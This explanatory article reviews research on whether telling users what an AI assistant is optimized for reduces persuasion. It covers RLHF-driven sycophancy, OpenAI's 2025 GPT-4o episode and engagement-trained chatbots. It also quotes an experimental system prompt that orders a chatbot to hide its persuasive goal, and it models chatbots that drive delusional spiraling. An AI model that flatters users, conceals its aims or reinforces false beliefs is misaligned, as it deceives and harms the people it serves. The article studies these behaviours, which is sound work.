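# Does telling users what an AI assistant is optimized for protect them from persuasion?

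## What an assistant is optimized for and what users can be told about it

An AI assistant is a computer program that converses with users, answering questions and helping with tasks such as writing, planning or shopping. It runs on a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies that build and deploy assistants shape the answers through training and written instructions, and have commercial reasons for doing so. Users see very little of this shaping. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed telling them more, in the hope that people who know what an assistant is optimized for will be harder to persuade.

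In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define persuasion as influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. They divide it into rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound argument, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. They concede that the two are hard to distinguish in practice. They also point out that a chatbot can persuade without being designed to, which makes it harder to say what a company ought to disclose.

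### Four meanings of "optimized for"

The phrase covers four different facts about an assistant, and a company could disclose any one of them while staying silent on the rest.

The training objective is the quantity that training pushes the model to increase, such as predicted human approval of its answers. Its effects are part of the model, no matter who deploys it.

The deployer's instructions come later, in the system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation and users normally do not see. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) used a system prompt in an experiment with 1,500 British adults, taking its wording from an earlier persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025). The prompt made persuading the user to support a given policy the chatbot's primary goal, called for still more agreement from people who already agreed,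 and included the instruction "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them." The researchers did not have to retrain the model, which would help with other tasks, such as a bread recipe, if given a different prompt.

A commercial incentive is what the company gains. It may be a fee from a seller or an engagement incentive, which is a reason to have people use the assistant longer or more often. An incentive affects the assistant's answers only if somebody acts on it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built an experimental bookshop in which a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. The incentive was the same in two versions of the shop, but in one the assistant only displayed the sponsored titles first and described them neutrally, while in the other it was instructed to persuade people to choose them.

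Finally, the resulting behaviour may not be what anyone intended. The best-known example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of merit.

### How rewarding approval produces flattery

Much of the worry about sycophancy concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a model toward answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that others copied. The researchers, at OpenAI, started from GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to do what the user wanted. Hired labelers wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. The labelers then ranked several answers to the same request. The researchers used these rankings to train a second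 model, the reward model, which scores any answer by how much a labeler would probably like it. The last step used no new human labels. The language model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r:

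P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The adjustment then raises the model's average score while penalizing large departures from the original model. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developers optimize, and rescales the results to add up to one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this result to trace flattery back to the raters.

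In an invented example, a user writes that a business plan is ready for the bank, but the plan leaves out the rent. The model can praise the plan or point out the missing rent, and before RLHF it praises 20% of the time. Raters who compare the two answers prefer the praise 60% of the time, some because it reads as kinder and others because they overlooked the rent themselves. A 60:40 split means odds of 1.5, so training multiplies the odds of praise by 1.5 to the power β. Praise rises from 20% to 27% with β at 1, and to 65% with β at 5. In the second case, the model praises the plan more often than raters preferred praise, although nobody asked for flattery at any stage. If the original model had never praised bad plans, this training would not have made it start.

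Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor sycophancy. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, sycophancy became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Because the researchers requested both kinds of answer, the percentage describes the reward models and doesn't measure how often any deployed assistant agrees with users' mistakes.

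In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment of many simultaneous changes, not a controlled test. A few days earlier, OpenAI had conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

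The episode shows that "optimized for" can mean very different things. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Part of the reward favoured it anyway, and trial users liked the result. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, then returned to the older version of the model. If it had posted a notice based on the Model Spec that week, users would have read that the assistant was supposed to avoid sycophancy while it was being sycophantic.

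Approval is also only part of what developers reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training also includes imitation of sample answers and rewards for results that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. OpenAI names correctness, helpfulness, safety and fit with the Model Spec as signals alongside whether users like an answer, and says that the weighting of these signals shapes the assistant's behaviour. Telling users only that "we trained this assistant to please you" would therefore omit most of what it was trained to do.

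### A chatbot trained to keep people talking

Developers can reward engagement as easily as approval. The documented case is an old one from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). The researchers used 50 million partial conversations and no human raters. In the version that retained users best, a reply counted as good if the user kept chatting and did not press the button for a different reply. A reward model learned to predict which replies would meet that test. The chatbot, small by present standards, then drafted several replies to each message (four in the standard setting), and the user saw only the one with the highest score. The chatbot's own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, did not change.

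In live tests that assigned users to versions with and without the scoring, conversations were up to 70% longer with it. After thirty days, retention of new users was 30.3% higher with the combined reward than with no reward. The paper is rough in places, with an "X%" placeholder where a result belongs, but its comparisons of different rewards are useful. Rewarding continued conversation alone lengthened chats by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%. Rewarding the absence of a retry lengthened chats by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. "Trained for engagement" can therefore refer to training on different measures, with different effects. The researchers did not report whether the replies were true or what users came to believe.

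Outsiders can't easily tell how closely today's assistants resemble this. Lambert observes that the public literature has barely explored character training, the tuning of a model's personality, and that researchers need to understand it to know how companies change models to maximize engagement.

### What a notice can contain

Notices differ in which of these facts they cover. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) placed banners above a chat window. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a card before the chat. Three of the samples below use wording from these notices. The sentences about incentives and training objectives are invented.

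| Kind of notice | Sample sentence | Slant a user can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity disclosure | "This chatbot is AI, not human." | None |
| Intent disclosure | "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." | Toward the chatbot's assigned position, if the notice names it |
| Incentive disclosure | "We earn a fee when you buy a product marked Sponsored." | Toward the marked products |
| Behaviour warning | "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." | Toward what the user already thinks |
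| Training objective | "We trained this assistant to give answers that people rate highly." | None on any particular question |

Real notices often combine these kinds of information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card named the policy, quoted the chatbot's instructions and revealed the order to hide its aim, so their result can't be attributed to any one of these. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) used a general warning that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present information selectively. This warning didn't tell users whether the chatbot in front of them would do so. A second version added which side the chatbot would take.

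Hardly anyone has tested the effect of telling users an assistant's training objective. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses a tutorial in which people play a language model going through training, including RLHF. The tutorial also covers persuasion tactics such as emotional appeals, so it does not isolate the effect of knowing the objective.

A notice that an assistant is optimized for approval may protect users less, even when it is true, because a reward for approval doesn't specify which position the assistant should favour. If someone instructs an assistant to "persuade the user to support this policy", a notice can disclose that aim. Shapira and colleagues describe a bias among raters towards whatever stance the user signals, which can operate on both sides of a dispute. A user who thinks rent control helps tenants and a user who thinks it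 hurts them may each get agreement, under the same notice.

People can't simply discount all agreement, because sometimes the user is right and the assistant should agree. On most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward favoured correction. The notice doesn't help users tell which agreement to discount.

The slant may not show up in any single statement either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in the selection of evidence people see. Suppose someone is trying to guess a hidden rule about number sequences and suspects "rising even numbers" when the rule is really "rising numbers". If an assistant offers 2, 4, 6 and 10, 12, 14, both examples are valid, and checking them for errors would turn up nothing. But the assistant has withheld examples like 3, 7, 8, which would have exposed the mistake.

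### What the studies measure

Whether a notice works depends on the outcome measured. Opinion of the assistant, such as ratings of its trustworthiness, objectivity or warmth, is the easiest to collect. Researchers usually measure change of belief by asking for an attitude before and after the conversation, often on a scale from 0 to 100, and comparing the shift with and without the notice. Choice is what people do, such as which book they take in the experimental shop of Salvi and colleagues. Over-reliance means following an assistant's advice when it is wrong or when one's own judgment would have been better, and measuring it requires questions with known answers. Discernment is the ability to accept good information and reject bad, and measuring it requires both kinds of information in the same experiment.

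People can trust an assistant less and still be just as influenced by it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to side with them. Warnings about the chatbot's behaviour lowered trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small. The warnings did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Some of those estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect as small as the one on trust, so the gap between trust and influence may be narrower than the paper's title suggests. The researchers offer two plausible explanations for such a gap, neither of them directly tested. They suggest that a label affects people's deliberate assessment of the chatbot, while flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, and ratings of that feeling did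 not fall. They also suspect that people accept such warnings as true of others but not of themselves. A simpler possibility is that people distrust an assistant but follow it anyway because they lack time or another source.

The mismatch ran the other way in Orchinik and Rand's two experiments. Warnings cut the chatbots' effect on political attitudes by about half, but trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, so measuring only trust would have made the warnings look ineffective. Orchinik and Rand asked about trust in AI in general, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the specific chatbot in use. Better detection may not change choices much either. In Salvi and colleagues' study, shoppers who got "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning became better at identifying promoted books but still chose them nearly as often.

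Even a real fall in belief change is ambiguous. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was instructed to argue from facts and evidence, so a person who moves less may be resisting pressure or ignoring good reasons. Suppose an assistant gives ten right answers and ten wrong ones, and an unwarned user accepts nine of the right and six of the wrong. After a warning, the user accepts six of the right and three of the wrong. Over-reliance has halved, but the user also rejects three more right answers and so still judges thirteen of the twenty correctly. Orchinik and Rand, whose chatbots always tried to persuade, identify the same problem and call for work on making people more discerning "rather than more generally skeptical".

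## What a rational listener gains from knowing the speaker's goal

Suppose an adviser always reports the truth plus a fixed bias. For example, an estate agent adds £20,000 to the value of a £300,000 house and says it is worth £320,000. A buyer who knows the size of the bias subtracts it and gets the right value. A buyer who knows only that agents exaggerate, and guesses that this one adds £10,000, settles on £310,000, which is still closer to the truth than the agent's figure. But a buyer who guesses £50,000 settles on £270,000, which is further from the truth than if they had believed the agent.

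Notices about AI assistants mostly leave users to guess how much to discount the assistant's advice. Ibrahim and colleagues tested banners warning people that a chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong, but the banners did not state how often this happened. In experiments with human advisers, people have tended to discount advice too little and inconsistently.

### Discounting a bias that varies

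Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, apply the same reasoning to sycophancy. In their model, two users lean opposite ways on a question with a numerical answer, and the assistant shifts its honest estimate toward the side each user favors. The users know the average shift and how much it varies, but not its size in their own conversation. They do best to subtract the average shift, then give the corrected answer less weight the more the shift varies.

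Suppose one user expects 10 and the other expects −10, and each corrects the assistant's answer for the average amount of flattery, then gives the corrected answer half the weight. If the assistant shifts its answers toward each user's view by exactly that amount, both recover the same honest estimate and the gap between them halves, from 20 to 10. If it shifts them by 5 more than expected, the corrected answers are still 10 apart, and the gap shrinks only to 15. At 10 more than expected, the gap doesn't shrink at all, and beyond that it widens. Only the unexpected part of the flattery distorts the corrected answers. A notice that gave the exact size of the shift would also give users reason to put more weight on the advice, because they could correct it precisely.

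Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people each made ten decisions, such as how much to invest or how much money to share. Their standard chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the side a participant already favored than against it. But talking to it brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Most of the 249 experts they surveyed had predicted the reverse. A chatbot prompted to be more sycophantic left the gap about the same as no chat did. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more (0.26 standard deviations) than the rest (0.10), as one would expect if experience teaches users how much to discount what a chatbot says. This evidence is indirect, because frequent users may differ in other ways and none of the participants received a notice.

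The subtraction also works only if the speaker doesn't react to it. If the estate agent learns that buyers subtract £20,000, he can add £40,000. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the listener is rational and knows what the speaker wants, the speaker in effect ends up reporting only a range in which the truth lies. The listener's estimate is right on average, but less precise than it would be with an unbiased adviser.

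Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, consider an audience in which some people believe whatever they hear. The speaker then inflates the message, sophisticated listeners infer the truth, and credulous ones overestimate. A speaker who cares about the average response inflates just enough to bring it to the level he wants. Suppose the agent wants buyers to overvalue the house by £10,000 on average. If half of them are credulous, he has to overstate its value by £20,000. If a notice then educates half of the credulous buyers, he has to overstate it by £40,000, and those who missed the notice are worse off than before. This result requires a speaker who adapts and who gives everyone the same message, as a financial analyst does with a published rating. The model would fit an AI assistant only if its developer retrained it or rewrote its instructions as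 users grew more cautious.

### The prosecutor and the judge

A speaker can also mislead without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to look for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies this case using a prosecutor and a judge. The judge is a Bayesian, so she revises her probabilities exactly as far as the evidence warrants. She wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

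Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she convicts 30. The prosecutor can get more convictions by designing an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and some of the innocent ones. If it incriminates x innocent people, the chance that an incriminated defendant is guilty is 30/(30 + x). The judge convicts if this is at least one half (the model assumes that she convicts when the odds are even), so x can be as high as 30. The prosecutor's best investigation therefore incriminates 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. The judge convicts 60 people, even though she knows that half of them are innocent.

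The judge's beliefs are correct on average. She puts the chance of guilt at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. But the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate, so only the prosecutor benefits from it. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right 70 times. With the investigation, 30 of her 60 convictions and all 40 acquittals are correct, which is also 70.

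Knowing the prosecutor's goal still protected the judge from a worse outcome. If she had taken every incriminating result as proof, he could have designed an investigation that incriminated everyone and won 100 convictions. She would gain far more if she could commit in advance to convicting only when she is at least 90% sure. The prosecutor could then incriminate only about three innocent people alongside the 30 guilty ones, and she would be right in about 97 of the 100 cases. How much she gains from knowing his goal therefore depends a great deal on whether she can use that knowledge to demand better evidence.

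### A chatbot that supports whatever the user suspects

The prosecutor wants one particular verdict, whereas a sycophantic chatbot's slant depends on the user's opinion, which may change during the conversation. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model this feedback between chatbot and user in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They use "delusional spiraling" to mean that people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs over long conversations with a chatbot.

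The model concerns a hypothesis H with two possible values. For instance, H = 0 could mean that a vaccine is dangerous and H = 1 that it is safe. In the simulations the truth is always H = 1. A conversation proceeds in rounds:

1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure of H = 0, she voices it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives k facts, each of which points toward one value of H.
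3. The chatbot makes a claim about one of the facts.
4. The user updates her belief and the next round begins.

With probability π, the sycophancy rate, the chatbot makes whichever claim will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. Chandra and colleagues also model a "factual" sycophant, which states only true facts but picks the one that best supports the user's opinion.

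A naive user assumes the chatbot is impartial. An informed user knows exactly how it chooses its claims but not how often it is sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate of sycophancy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then infers both H and the rate from the replies. She is like someone who has read a behaviour warning far more precise than any company could fit on a banner.

One round shows how much this knowledge helps. In the simulations, k is 2, and a fact points toward the true value of H with probability 3/5 and toward the false one with probability 2/5. Suppose the user is undecided, says that she leans toward H = 0, and hears a true fact that supports it. A naive user reasons that such a fact turns up 60% of the time if H = 0 and 40% if H = 1, so her confidence in H = 0 rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.60.

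Now suppose she knows that the chatbot always picks a true fact that supports her view if it has one. She learns from the reply only that at least one of the two facts supported her view. The chance of that is 1 − (2/5)² = 0.84 if H = 0 and 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64 if H = 1, so her confidence rises to 0.84/(0.84 + 0.64), or about 0.57.

The correction is small when the chatbot agrees with the user and larger when it contradicts her. This chatbot contradicts her only if both facts are against her, so an informed user's confidence drops to 0.31, whereas a naive user's drops to 0.40. Before the reply, there is a 74% chance that the chatbot will agree and a 26% chance that it will contradict her. Weighted by these chances, the informed user's confidence averages 0.50, exactly where it began. The naive user's averages 0.55, so on average she moves toward whatever she said.

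An informed user can be right on average and still act wrongly. Suppose she will cancel her vaccination if she thinks danger is at least 55% likely, and the vaccine is in fact safe. An impartial chatbot would give her an alarming fact 40% of the time, but the factual sycophant does so 64% of the time. When it does, she puts the probability of danger at 57% and cancels, even though she has accounted for its method perfectly. If her threshold were 58%, one alarming fact would never be enough to make her cancel, while a naive user would still cancel 64% of the time. Whether knowing the chatbot's goal changes her decision depends on how close she already was to cancelling.

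For the full simulations, Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. All users began undecided. A conversation counted as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis.

Naive users almost never spiraled with an impartial chatbot. Even a sycophancy rate of 0.1 raised the risk significantly, and half of them spiraled at a rate of 1, because the chatbot then reinforced whichever opinion they had voiced first. A chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less harm than the sycophantic one at every rate. A sycophantic chatbot that stuck to facts caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one that invented claims, but still significantly more than an impartial chatbot.

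Informed users spiraled much less often at every rate. With the inventing sycophant, their risk was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, then declined from 0.6 upward. Constant agreement revealed the chatbot's sycophancy, and users stopped believing it. The factual sycophant was more effective against informed users, raising their risk significantly from a rate of 0.2 upward. Chandra and colleagues suspect that slanted selection is harder to detect among true facts than among invented ones.

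The risk that remains for informed users is small, and its upper limit can be calculated. Suppose the vaccine is dangerous in 10,000 conversations and safe in another 10,000, with the sycophancy rates spread evenly, as the user expects. If her 99% confidence is justified, at least 99 users must be rightly convinced of danger for every one who is wrongly convinced. At most 10,000 users can be rightly convinced, so at most 101 can be wrongly convinced, about 1% of the conversations in which the vaccine is safe. This limit applies to the average over all sycophancy rates, and the risk at a particular rate can be higher. Even so, for an ideal reasoner, knowing about sycophancy removes most of a risk that reaches 50% for the naive user. This result favors disclosure more than the paper's title suggests. Chandra and colleagues answer this kind of reassurance by citing a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's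 chief executive, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

When the chatbot is highly sycophantic, informed users conclude that it is unreliable, discount what it tells them and stay close to fifty-fifty. This protects them from the false belief but also keeps them from learning the true one.

### Evidence that never arrives

Batista and Griffiths analyze a more extreme form of selection in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a user tells a chatbot her current guess, and the chatbot generates examples as if that guess were true. She doesn't know this and treats each example as new evidence about the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over the guesses she might have stated, her beliefs are the same after an example as before it. As a group, such users get no closer to the truth, but each becomes more confident in the guess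 she started with.

The judge's average belief also matched her starting belief, but her beliefs still tracked the truth to some extent. She put the chance of guilt at 50% for every guilty defendant and at about 21%, on average, for innocent ones. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user can also learn something about the truth, as long as the chatbot reports real facts at least some of the time. In Batista and Griffiths' model, the examples depend only on the user's guess, so they contain no information about which guess is right. A user who knew this would ignore them and keep her original confidence. Disclosure would prevent false certainty, but she would still need to find the answer elsewhere.

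In a test of this prediction, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about number sequences over three rounds with a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but the opening example, 2-4-6, suggests narrower rules such as "increases by 2". Among people whose chatbot drew even-number sequences at random, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot and 8.4% of those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. On a 100-point scale, confidence rose by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot and 9.5 with the confirming one, but fell by 56.8 with the random sequences. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they became less confident because the sequences had contradicted their guesses. People in this group were also more likely to drop out before the final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% with the confirming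 chatbot), so the difference in confidence is less certain than it looks.

No one in this experiment received a warning. The experiment supports the claim that selected examples mislead people who don't know about the selection, but it doesn't show whether telling them would have lowered their confidence to a sensible level.

Informed users could check the chatbot's answers, but how they check may affect the answers they get. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that publicly commits to a rule for turning its assistant's honest estimates into answers. The user knows the rule but doesn't know whether the assistant is as reliable on her topic as the company advertises, and the company wants her to think it is.

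Suppose she expects a repair to cost £1,000 and the assistant finds evidence pointing to £2,000. An honest assistant would say £1,800 if its evidence were good and perhaps £1,400 if it were weaker, so bolder answers look more competent. If she checks every answer equally often, the company does best to exaggerate all of them. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, it does best to pull at least some answers toward what she already believes, because she is less likely to check those. Honest reporting is never the company's best policy in this model, even though the user knows what the policy is. If companies do respond to checking in this way, a warning that led people to check only the answers that surprised them could encourage the flattery it was meant to counter.

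### How far the models apply to real people

Chandra and colleagues describe the ideal Bayesian as an upper bound on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. This is too strong in one respect, because someone who ignores the chatbot or is too stubborn to change her mind never spirals. The Bayesian user aims for accuracy, so she learns what she can from an unreliable source and accepts some risk of error. She also has fewer options than a real person, since she can't consult anyone else, end the conversation early, or pretend to hold the opposite view to see how the chatbot responds.

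In most other respects she is better off than real users. She knows how often true and false hypotheses produce supporting facts, how many facts the chatbot can choose from and what rule it follows. She does the calculation a hundred times without a mistake. She takes no pride in her theories and doesn't need company. She also starts undecided, which is plausible for a disputed medical question but odd for the kind of belief the paper tries to explain. Chandra and colleagues note that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of spiraling throughout, though the differences between chatbots and users remain.

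Real chatbots also differ from the simulated one, but evidence from real chats is consistent with the feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues assume. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking, many of them from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labeled the messages that endorsed a delusion, and the researchers estimated how strongly each such message predicted later ones. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one without any influence from chatbot to user. However, timing alone can't prove cause, and the sample consists of people for whom things went badly.

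Averaged over the conversations, though, the strongest influence was the effect of the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. The simulated chatbot responds only to the opinion the user voices in the current round. This difference matters for disclosure because informed users in the simulation detect sycophancy from how the replies follow their opinions. A chatbot that kept supporting a delusion after the user began to have doubts would look less sycophantic, and the user might not connect a warning about sycophancy with its behavior.

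None of these models includes the step from reading a notice to reasoning like the informed user. The simulated user either applies the knowledge in every round or lacks it entirely. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who eventually suspected that their chatbots were being sycophantic but kept spiraling. Eugene Torres, an accountant, had come to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

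## Experiments that warned people of a human persuader's intent

Since at least 1961, psychologists have studied how people get from learning a persuader's goal to acting on it, a step that these models leave out. The persuaders in their experiments were human, such as visiting speakers, salespeople and voices on tape. Most of the experiments tested the effect of telling people that the speaker intended to persuade them, what position the speaker would take, or both. None disclosed anything like a training objective.

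### Seeing an act as a tactic

Much of the later research on disclosure starts from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994). In this model, a person facing a sales pitch draws on three kinds of knowledge. A man buying a mattress knows something about mattresses (topic knowledge) and about the shop and the salesman (agent knowledge). He also has persuasion knowledge, which covers what persuaders want, which tactics they use, how well those tactics work, whether they are fair, and how to cope with them. People acquire persuasion knowledge over a lifetime, partly by trying to persuade others.

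Persuasion knowledge can change how a person interprets an act. Suppose a woman at the gym asks a man how he has been sleeping, and they have a pleasant chat. A week later he learns that she sells mattresses, and he now sees her question as the start of a pitch. Friestad and Wright call this a "change of meaning". They expected it to disrupt the tactic, because the man would start thinking about what she is doing and feel more detached from her. An intent disclosure is meant to cause this change before the conversation starts.

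People may recognize a tactic without resisting it. Friestad and Wright assume that people want to control the outcome, and accepting a good offer is one way to do that. Isaac and Grayson (2017) found in *Beyond Skepticism* that thinking about an advertiser's tactic could make the advertisement more credible, provided people considered the tactic trustworthy. The man may recognize a 100-night free trial as a sales tactic and also reason that too many customers would return a bad mattress for the company to offer one. Some users might similarly take "we trained this assistant to give answers that people rate highly" as a recommendation.

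### Warnings of intent and warnings of position

Forewarning means telling people, before they receive a message, that the speaker wants to persuade them or what the speaker will argue. A warning of intent might be "this speaker is trying to change your mind", while a warning of topic and position might be "this speaker will argue for higher bus fares". Psychologists have proposed several ways such warnings could work, and some fit one kind of warning better than the other.

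A warning may help people resist persuasion by prompting them to counterargue, or think of objections. They can start before the message arrives, but only if they know its topic and have time to think. A warning may also provoke reactance, the psychologist Jack Brehm's term for resistance to a felt threat to one's freedom. A person who hears that someone wants to change her mind may resist to keep the choice her own, whatever the topic. She may also distrust the speaker and discount the message. Reactance and distrust require no preparation, so a warning of intent could trigger either even if it came just before the message.

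Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, warned people of either persuasive intent or a message's topic and position, ten minutes before the message or just before it began. Warnings of intent reduced persuasion at both times, but warnings of topic and position did so only with the ten-minute delay, as one would expect if people needed the time to prepare objections.

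Petty and Cacioppo studied how people prepare for a persuasive message in two experiments published in 1977. They told students the topic and position of an unwelcome message a few minutes ahead, and had them list their thoughts while they waited. The warned students were already producing objections and reasons for their own view. After the message, they stood about 0.75 standard deviations further from the speaker's position than students who had heard no message. In the second experiment, some students received no warning but still listed their thoughts on the topic beforehand, and they resisted about as well. This suggests that thinking about the topic beforehand protected the students, and that a warning is just one way to prompt that thinking.

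In 1979 Petty and Cacioppo played students a taped argument for a new university policy, and warned some of them just beforehand that the tape was meant to persuade them. For some students the policy would take effect soon enough to apply to them, and for others it was years away. Among those it would affect, the warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 standard deviations, a very large effect. Among the others the difference was 0.17 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The first estimate comes from 41 students and is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 1.99), but even the lower end of that interval is well above the estimate for the other students.

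### How much warnings reduced persuasion

Benoit (1998) pooled 12 studies that measured attitudes after the message and found an average correlation of 0.18 between warning and resistance, equivalent to a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, found almost the same difference, 0.38, across 17 studies. A negative number in the table means that warned listeners were less persuaded than people who heard the same message without a warning.

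| Comparison in Wood and Quinn's meta-analysis | Studies | Effect of the warning (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 17 | −0.38 (−0.48 to −0.28) |
| Warning of intent only | 5 | −0.45 (−0.64 to −0.26) |
| Warning of topic and position only | 7 | −0.42 (−0.58 to −0.26) |
| Topic with high personal stakes | 6 | −0.92 (−1.22 to −0.63) |
| Topic with low personal stakes | 6 | −0.01 (−0.25 to 0.23) |
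| Distraction between warning and message | 3 | +0.20 (−0.11 to 0.50) |

An average effect of 0.38 is respectable for a sentence or two of text, but it leaves much of the persuasion intact. In Fukada's 1986 experiment, warned listeners ended up 0.85 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who never heard it, and 0.54 further from it than unwarned listeners. The message therefore moved unwarned listeners by roughly 1.39 standard deviations, and the warning removed about two fifths of that. The same calculation gives about a third for Hass and Grady's last-minute warnings. Orchinik and Rand's warnings about chatbots cut persuasion by about half, slightly more than in either of these experiments.

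The contrast between high and low stakes is the most striking result in the table, and it comes from experiments that deliberately varied the stakes. It is probably somewhat exaggerated, because two experiments by Chen and colleagues (1992) found very large effects, of 2.3 and 2.7 standard deviations, with only 10 and 20 people per group. Without those two, and with the other four weighted in the usual way, the high-stakes effect falls to about 0.6, while the low-stakes effect stays close to zero. One of those four found the opposite pattern, with more resistance on a tuberculosis X-ray campaign than on the election of a disliked politician. The general pattern still matters for AI assistants, because people ask them many questions on which they have no strong view and little at stake, and this evidence suggests that a warning would help least with those questions.

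Wood and Quinn describe the thinking that warnings provoked as biased. In their account, people with something at stake would have thought about the message anyway, and the warning turned their thinking toward objections. If warnings had instead made people more careful, they would have resisted weak arguments and still accepted good ones. Wood and Quinn tested whether the strength of the arguments changed the effect of a warning and found no significant difference. With so few studies they could easily have missed one, but nothing in their results suggests that forewarning improved discernment. The experiments counted any movement toward the speaker's position as persuasion, whether or not that position had merit.

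The evidence on how warnings work is less settled than Wood and Quinn imply. Warnings of intent worked no better than warnings of position, which they take as evidence against reactance. But this comparison is between different experiments, and the intent warnings tended to accompany messages that the researchers had advertised as highly persuasive. Two kinds of warning can also have equally large effects for different reasons.

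Distraction is a better test of whether resistance depends on preparing objections. It probably does if a task that occupies people's minds abolishes the effect of a warning, as happened in the last row of the table. However, all three studies in that row used warnings of topic and position. Wood and Quinn found three more studies that combined distraction with a delay. Two also used warnings of topic and position, and showed no clear resistance. Hass and Grady's included warnings of intent, and warned listeners moved 0.76 standard deviations less than unwarned ones despite the distraction. This was a single experiment with 60 people in the comparison, and the figure combines both kinds of warning, but it leaves open the possibility that disclosing intent still protects people who are too busy to argue back. That is encouraging for a notice that people read on their way to doing something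 else.

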